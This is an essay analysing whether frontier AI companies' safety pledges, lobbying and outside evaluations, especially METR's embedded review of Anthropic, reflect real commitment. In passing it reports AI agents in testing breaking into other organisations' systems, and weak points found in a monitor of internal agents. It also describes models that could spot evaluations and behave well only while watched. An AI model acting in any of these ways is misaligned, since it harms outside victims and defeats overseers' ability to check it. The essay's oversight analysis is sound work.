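After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Two weeks later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) said that OpenAI "has supported" it. Both descriptions are understandable, because in its 2025 request OpenAI accepted the idea of safety rules but asked for a way around the state's version.

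OpenAI wanted a new rule for cases where a model under development or testing gets past another organisation's security without permission and reads, changes or destroys protected material. The developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. This would have been inconvenient for OpenAI itself. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and that company officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it. The rule would require notice after a break-in but would not stop a company from running the test.

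On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors
- SB 1119, which requires audits, parental controls and other protections for young users of companion chatbots
- AB 1864, which makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards

Lehane wrote that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of these bills earlier and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had gone further and lobbied against some of them. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement came too late to affect its votes. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day and SB 1119 the next day.

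SB 1119 could change what OpenAI offers teenagers, but as Lehane describes the four bills, none would let California stop the company from training or releasing a frontier model. Supporting them let OpenAI begin backing regulation while giving up fairly little. OpenAI also had a particular reason to support SB 1119, which is popularly named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*).

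Google and Meta can leave much of this argument to trade associations. Both belong to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that differing state rules would burden smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted a single national standard. An association's position doesn't reliably show what each member would accept, but it lets members oppose a bill without signing opposition letters themselves.

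### Political spending

Companies and their executives have also put money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that OpenAI now lists as one it has supported. Brockman's donations were his own, so they don't prove that OpenAI's endorsement was insincere, but Bores had good reason to give the money more weight than the endorsement.

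Meta set up its own political funds in 2025 and put $20 million into one for California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is better evidence of Anthropic's preferences than a blog post, although it was only about 0.4% of the company's revenue for that quarter. It also gives Anthropic some influence over what the safeguards will be.

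Federal lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Companies have to list the bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to say whether they supported or opposed them.

### Five principles for a federal law

Anthropic's early proposals were modest transparency laws and export controls, which Amodei described in June 2026 as "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He then asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay went further and set out five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises them in detail.

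| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does or plans to do | Could it stop or delay training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports before training or internal deployment, not just release | Has begun assessing internal training and use | Not by itself |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block | Lets outsiders test some models, but without a power to block | Yes |
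| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Hosts METR staff | Not by itself |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model helps build its successors | Plans to try a 14-day wait | Yes |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that are too capable for their safeguards | Decides for itself when to delay | Yes |

Amodei calls Anthropic's own actions "first steps" towards the framework. These steps are furthest along where the law would constrain the company least. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that the 14-day wait Anthropic plans to try is shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. If a company finished a much better model every 75 days, a 14-day wait would let it use each model for 61 days before the next one was ready. A 60-day wait would leave 15 days, and with a 90-day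 wait its researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old.

The difference doesn't show that Anthropic is insincere, because a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that didn't, whereas a law would delay them all. For the same reason, observers can't use Anthropic's voluntary version to judge whether it would accept the legal one.

The access principle has proved hard to carry out. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could game mandatory risk reports, and asks who would judge whether a report was good enough.

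An earlier draft bill from Anthropic gives another reason for caution. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft, which Politico obtained in October, would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

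A rule based on predicted harm is hard to enforce before a release. If a model can find serious software flaws but nobody can say how many people an attack would hurt, officials might never prove that the model exceeded the rule's limit. Under the November pacing principle, an agency would only need to show that the model had reached a set capability without the required safeguards. According to Hot Air's summary, the agency could also block models that posed no imminent danger. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking for a considerably stronger government power. Critics may have persuaded Anthropic or just embarrassed it, but the change made the proposal more binding on the company itself.

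### What OpenAI wants from Congress

In September, OpenAI called for common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates". These gates would constrain OpenAI only if it were barred from releasing models that failed the tests. Lehane writes that governments should agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say who could order OpenAI to stop or what test result would require it.

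The company's more detailed blueprint, published in June, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the tests, thresholds or assessors. If Congress enacted a law in that form, states would immediately lose some powers, while the federal safeguards meant to replace them would still need to be built.

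Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's outline as more detailed, with more explicit limits, than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some lawmakers think it is still far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, which both companies say they may eventually build.

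### Who would override state law

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that states should be "free to go further in most areas" and that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In 2025 he publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them. Anthropic's position in June 2026 was less firm. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law.

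OpenAI now supports state laws too, but Lehane repeatedly says this is only "until Congress acts". He hopes that states will adopt similar safeguards and that Congress will then write them into federal law, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He says this doesn't mean freezing the requirements, but he doesn't say whether a state could still go beyond the federal standard once Congress has acted.

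The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected that the restriction would last three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her version clearly fits Amodei's principles better, while OpenAI's published statements are compatible with either version.

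### Safety techniques as a way to influence regulation

Companies can also influence a law through the research they do and how they describe it. Yew and Judge build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks were designed to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes existing law easier to escape, from change, which leads to more favourable law. His main example of change was lobbying, and Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can have the same effect.

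End-to-end encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. It protects users' privacy, and because the company can't read the messages either, it may also save the cost of handling government requests for them. The company can truthfully advertise the privacy benefit without mentioning any savings.

If companies develop the tests for AI models, officials come to rely on those companies as the technical experts. If the companies then describe the science as immature, lawmakers have a reason to wait, and voluntary "if-then" commitments, such as threshold policies, take the place of legislation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should concentrate on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices, and Amodei used almost the same word about SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that alignment techniques can make it harder to decide who is liable when a system causes harm, because the process appears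 automatic and hides the human work behind it.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people. Their argument is about effects rather than motives, so it can hold even if every researcher involved is sincere. That also makes the argument hard to test, because almost any useful safety research might influence a law. The science of testing was immature in 2024, as Anthropic's later trouble with its own thresholds confirmed, and an honest adviser would have told lawmakers so.

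In 2024, Amodei warned against prescriptive rules because the science of testing was immature. Two years later he asked for mandatory tests with a power to block models, even though the tests had arguably become harder to interpret. A company that had cited immaturity purely to delay regulation would have had good reason to keep citing it. But Amodei never said in 2024 how mature the science had to be, so nobody could have held him to a threshold.

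Some sceptics think warnings about future AI influence regulators in a similar way. Scientific American described their view that Anthropic's statements can draw regulatory scrutiny "to the frontier while Anthropic continues racing toward it". An agency that spends its budget on self-improving AI has less left for fraud or privacy. Still, Amodei's proposals would direct that scrutiny at his own company's training runs, so it seems unlikely that he is trying to avoid it.

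### Why a company might support regulation

A company might support a weak law to prevent a strong one. OpenAI's 2025 proposals fit this explanation well, since they offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules. So does Anthropic's leaked draft, at least as its critics read it. Amodei's November position is harder to explain this way. A company seeking a weak federal law to shield itself would normally ask for preemption and protection from lawsuits, and he rejected both. The September accord did not help companies avoid new state law either, because Newsom signed an AI employment bill the next day (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary promises could endanger the public, which is an argument for legislation.

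Another possible motive is to raise rivals' costs. To use invented numbers, a $20 million annual bill for audits and evaluators would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect the companies want such rules to protect their dominance. Both companies reply that the rules should cover only frontier developers, so the legal definition of a frontier model is important. According to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. California and New York set it at 10^26, and Hot Air says today's frontier models use around 10^27, or 100 times Anthropic's threshold. If this is accurate, the law would have covered many developers well behind the leaders. Amodei maintains that the rules Anthropic supports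 apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies.

Hot Air also alleges that the available auditors are too close to Anthropic, through funding and personal ties, to be independent. It overstates its case by treating the auditors and Anthropic as almost the same organisation, but a law that let auditors with such ties inspect Anthropic's competitors would be a real problem. Amodei's outline allows evaluators to come directly from the government, which could solve it.

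The speed limit and the pacing rule fit this explanation less well. They would restrict the most capable model first, giving companies that are behind time to catch up. One critic quoted by Hot Air accuses Anthropic of wanting this because it has fallen behind. But who benefits would depend on who was ahead when the law took effect, and Anthropic can't know that while Congress is still debating. American rules would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, which could hurt every company that asked for the rules.

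The remaining explanation is that executives want to be more careful but would lose too much by doing so alone. Amodei's support for blocking powers, longer waits and continued liability fits this explanation, because all three would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. The amendments he requested to SB 1047 in 2024 fit less well. That bill would also have applied to every large developer in California, yet he asked for less enforcement before harm occurred. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules fits only loosely, because the company hasn't said who could stop a model.

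Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. A company might support compulsory audits because it wants its rivals inspected, or because it already has auditors and knows smaller competitors don't. It might prefer federal rules because it wants one strong standard, or because it wants to escape stronger state rules. Limiting a law to frontier developers spares small companies, which is evidence against a motive of raising rivals' costs, but it may also make the law easier to weaken, because the few companies it covers are the ones best able to lobby over its details. Even a costly donation to candidates who favour safeguards is ambiguous until those candidates have to vote on a particular bill.

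## Which evidence separates a commitment from a symbolic concession

Evidence that fits several explanations can still favour commitment if a committed company would be more likely to produce it than a deflecting one. The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. In his model, getting a degree takes less effort for productive people than for others. If the extra pay makes that effort worthwhile only for productive applicants, only they will get degrees, and employers can rely on the degree as a sign of productivity even if the course taught nothing useful.

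### When a safety measure works as a signal

Imagine two companies. The committed one is willing to let safety change its decisions, while the deflecting one only wants to escape scrutiny. A measure brings either company a benefit B, in trust, recruits or lighter regulation. It costs the committed company c₁ and the deflecting company c₂. The measure separates them only when

c₁ ≤ B < c₂

The committed company can then adopt the measure without losing by it, and the deflecting company can't.

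Suppose the benefit of making a concession, B, is 30 (all numbers here are invented). Signing a general statement costs either company 1, so both sign. Halting all training for two years would cost either company 500, so both refuse. Neither choice helps an observer tell the companies apart. A delay that costs 40 in lost sales does. The committed company values the safety work it can do in that time at 15, so its net cost is 25 and it accepts. The deflecting company places no value on the work, so it would lose 10 overall and refuses.

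The cost therefore has to be high and also differ between the two companies. The benefit matters too. If both companies are about to sell shares and a reputation for caution is worth 45 to each, both will accept the delay. Anthropic disclosed its training delay while preparing its stock market listing, which is a reason to give the delay somewhat less weight. A legal penalty for false statements makes a signal more informative because it raises c₂ and barely affects c₁.

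*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, which a company pays at the start, such as building a testing facility
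- instalment costs, which it pays over time, such as continuing verification
- reducible costs, which it pays at the start but may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret

The more easily a company can rewrite its threshold policy, the less the policy binds it. OpenAI's promise of computing power should have been an instalment cost, borne over time, but it had no delivery schedule. Anthropic's security work is closer to a reducible cost, because protecting a valuable product from theft offsets some of the expense.

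### How much one piece of evidence should change a belief

Outsiders don't know B, c₁ or c₂, but they can estimate how often each kind of company would adopt a measure. Suppose there are 100 committed companies and 100 deflecting ones, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being committed. The percentages here are invented.

- If 95% of committed companies and 90% of deflecting ones would sign a pledge, 185 companies sign. The chance that a signatory is committed is 95/185, or about 51%.
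- If 40% of committed companies and 10% of deflecting ones would accept a costly delay, 50 companies accept it. The chance that one of them is committed is 40/50, or 80%.

It would take 26 such pledges to provide as much evidence as the one delay, even if each pledge were independent evidence. In practice they would not be independent, because a company that signs one pledge for public relations will sign the next for the same reason.

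Refusing the pledge is more informative than signing it. Only five committed companies and ten deflecting ones refuse the pledge, so the chance that a refuser is committed falls to 33%. Refusing the delay lowers the chance only to 40%, because most committed companies would refuse the delay too.

A delay can be much weaker evidence of commitment when the company may have had another reason for it. If another 20 deflecting companies would delay because they were short of chips, 70 companies would accept the delay, and the chance that any given one of them was committed would fall from 80% to 57%. A chip shortage is one of the rival explanations for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos.

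Two people could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the company because they started with different beliefs. After the delay in the 80% example, a sceptic who began with a 10% chance that the company was committed would reach 31%, while a supporter who began at 90% would reach 97%.

### Did a decision change, and what did the change cost?

The best evidence for judging a delay would be a document from before its announcement that shows when the company intended to start a run or launch a model, and what chips and staff it had reserved for that date. A company could fake such a plan by choosing an unrealistically early date and then "delaying" to the real one, but reserved chips are harder to fake than a date. A sincere company may still have no firm plan, because research schedules change often.

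METR's work inside Anthropic provided new information about the company's plans. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. This gives some support to the suggestion that Anthropic was due for a gap between large training runs in November anyway, but it doesn't settle the question, since a company can start one run while still refining the results of another.

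The next test is whether a training or release decision changed. Evidence would include a postponed launch, a removed function or a run restarted with different data, together with a record showing that a safety finding was the reason. A company can fake this by citing safety when it holds back a product that wasn't ready. A rigorous review will sometimes find nothing wrong, so a single unchanged release isn't suspicious, but a long series of them would be. If each release had a 20% chance of needing a change (another invented figure), the chance of ten consecutive releases needing none would be about 11%.

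Sales forecasts and records of how the company used its chips would be good evidence of a measure's net cost. Companies can exaggerate the cost by quoting lost sales and leaving out what they earned from the spare chips. A cheap measure can still protect people, but we learn little about a company from its decision to adopt one.

### Would anyone find out, and would it matter?

Outside verification means that someone the company doesn't control has seen the relevant records and can publish what they show. A company can appear to meet this requirement by choosing a friendly auditor, a narrow question or a convenient set of documents. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much access can matter. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood originally planned two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They received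 a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A company may still have good reasons to refuse access, such as protecting customers' privacy or the security of its systems.

A penalty is evidence of commitment only if it is large enough to matter and the company doesn't control whether it applies. Fines, lawsuits and a regulator's power to block a release could all count. A strict-looking penalty in the company's own policy doesn't count if the company can waive it, and neither does a fine that is trivial beside its revenue. Where no law exists, the absence of a penalty isn't the company's fault, but the company could create one, for example by depositing money with a trustee who must give it away if the company misses a deadline.

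The sixth test is whether a company leaves a rule unchanged as a model comes close to triggering it, then complies even when that requires a sacrifice. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published by Obsolete, describes one revision that failed this test, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published the tests for ASL-4.

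An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company had discussed dropping the promise in a marked-up PDF, but didn't explicitly mention it in its main list of revisions.

The usual innocent explanation for such a revision is that the company has learned something. This is more convincing if the company announces the change before it knows how the rule would apply to its next model, and publishes the evidence that changed its mind. Lack of time is another explanation that doesn't require any intention to deceive. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published in 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit",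 if AI became very risky within a few years, because they wouldn't have time to prepare the safeguards.

A company can also decide that a rule doesn't apply. Transformer reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although the White House commitments called for reports on all significant new models. The word "significant" leaves room for argument about which models need a report, as the label "experimental" did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

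### Conduct inside the company and in the legislature

A measure covers internal deployment if it applies from the day staff first use a model. Useful evidence would include an assessment dated before that day and a log of which jobs used the model. A company could evade the measure by applying it only to finished versions or by describing most internal work as safety research. Some early use is unavoidable because staff can't test a model without running it.

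METR pointed out this gap in a January 2025 article, arguing that AI models can be dangerous before their release and that testing before deployment isn't enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed whole companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each launch. METR examined whether a company's internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

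The last test compares what a company tells the public with what it asks of lawmakers. Draft bills, letters and donations are better evidence than speeches. For example, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that, as Tech Trenches points out, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics thought this would cancel parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording. Drafts are often starting positions for negotiation, and a company can sincerely want regulation while disliking a particular bill. Conversely, a company can pass the test by endorsing a bill whose fate is already settled, or by letting a trade association oppose the bill on its behalf.

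### The eight cases compared

The table applies these tests to the cases. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question, and "partly" often covers companies that behaved differently from one another.

| Case | Earlier plan | Changed decision | Net cost | Outside check | Penalty | Kept under pressure | Covers internal use | Matches lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
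| Government pledges | Unknown | Unknown | Probably small | Partly | No | Unknown | Partly | Mixed |
| OpenAI's 20% promise | Unknown | Unknown | Probably small | No | No | No, insiders say | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Anthropic's threshold policy | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| System cards | Unknown | Partly | Probably small | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
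| Models withheld in 2026 | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Partly | No | No fixed rule | No | Mixed |
| Safeguards for OpenAI's internal tests | Unknown | After the attack | Unknown | Partly | Lawsuit pending | Disputed | Partly | Closer since the attack |
| Training pauses | Partly | Probably | Unknown | No | Partly | Too early | Partly | Mostly, for Anthropic |
| Positions on legislation | Not applicable | Not yet | Probably small | Partly | No | Mixed | In some proposals | Mixed |

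The clearest changes in training and release decisions came from companies acting alone. No public record shows that any of the joint pledges changed one of these decisions. A pledge that six or 16 companies can all accept may be too weak to constrain any of them. But individual decisions are easier to trace, so the joint pledges may have had effects that nobody recorded.

The evidence is weakest in the net cost column. No company has published what a safety measure cost it after offsets, even for the measures that probably cost the most. The companies must have at least rough estimates, because they forecast sales and ration chips among their teams. The prior plans column has a similar gap. Most of its unknowns concern documents that may already exist, so an outsider with access to them could resolve those unknowns without new research.

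Companies tended to extend their rules to internal work only after something had gone wrong there, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

Adding up the favourable marks would be a mistake, because a total would treat a missing penalty as equal to a broken promise and count related evidence twice. A penalty, for instance, rarely matters without an outside check, because nobody can prove a breach. An "unknown" shouldn't count as a failure, because that would give companies a reason to publish whatever fills the gap with the least effort.

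### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers could resolve some of the table's unknowns, though early reviews were too limited to do so. METR evaluated versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, but the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not audited either model. The work was an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement and did not provide meaningful oversight.

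By October 2025, Anthropic was giving METR unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, and it supplied more non-public evidence when METR asked. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. In May 2026, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research (METR, 2026). A company that wanted only reassurance would have had little reason to choose a reviewer that could publish such a conclusion.

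Embedded evaluation goes further because reviewers work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under the terms of 15 October, six METR staff get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

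Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. On those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. A company could therefore truthfully say it has "independent evaluators" when some of them can't publish without permission.

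### METR's review of Anthropic, November 2026

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. One reviewed the claims about automated research in the company's August risk report. The other measured how much AI was speeding up the company's work, using internal data that METR examined from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

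uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, lists what METR saw. It included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed the staff responsible.

METR used this evidence in several steps:

1. It compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
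2. It checked whether Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before, and confidently ruled this out as the cause.
3. It used interviews, surveys and internal analyses to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its estimate was about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.
4. It looked for shortages of data, computing power or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but had changed its mind about several of them during the review.

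METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so this was the view of most of the staff on the project.

Access to unreleased models changed the estimate of acceleration. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

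In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce equal gains for the company. For example, if a project's time is split equally between coding and waiting for experiments, making only the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster.

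The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate real progress, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's newest models became less reliable in everyday coding for much of the period. That is one customer's experience, but it fits METR's warning that a faster rise in benchmark scores may not extend to less well-defined work.

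### What the review added, and what Anthropic removed

METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic stated in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

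That statement could be accurate even on METR's later figures. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A report can leave too mild an impression even when each sentence is defensible, and a reader who has only the public version will struggle to notice.

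Mowshowitz had been more positive about the August report when it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. The report moderately improved his view, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could examine part of that presumption in its review because it had seen both versions.

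For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the embedded agreement limits redactions to defined categories. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The company removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

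His argument is plausible, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish only whether it agreed, which would help check METR's judgement without giving competitors the details.

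The findings are ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's motives. A report that a company has doubled its speed of progress could attract investors, and this one appeared two weeks before the listing. METR's criticism of the public risk report is harder to explain as advertising.

The review also created a test of whether Anthropic follows its rules when they constrain it. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress into one. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, by then at METR, who thought from reading the report and the policy that this threshold "has already been crossed". METR's central figure of 1.9 is just short of two, but the range around it extends well above and below, so Anthropic could defend either answer. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. The most useful part would be an explanation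 of what evidence Anthropic would accept that it had crossed the threshold.

### What evaluators could check next

METR asked about the pace of research, not whether Anthropic's training delay had changed its plans. An embedded evaluator could check that quite easily. If a company gave its evaluator each quarter's training schedule in advance, the evaluator could later confirm that a run had moved, and by how many weeks, without publishing the dates. The evaluator could check the 14-day rule against usage logs in the same way. It could also compare the chips promised to a safety team with the chips the team used, if the company gave it access to those records.

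Some safeguards are better tested by attacking them than by inspecting them. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a test doesn't depend on the company's description of its own safeguards.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. Apollo argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because its answers and written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised the test. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could hinder this kind of research if the company interprets the exclusion broadly.

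Publication rights remain unsettled. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, while OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced METR's stronger terms. Like lobbying, these negotiations help test a company's commitment because they show what it sought privately after making a public promise.

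The company also chooses its evaluator and can end the arrangement. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it free access and tokens. In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money, though it still needs their cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Companies were also discussing whether to stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would help protect trade secrets but make the companies harder to compare.

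Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Six people could check a date, a log or a budget, but they could not vouch for everything the company does. Unlike METR, bank examiners also report to an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct.
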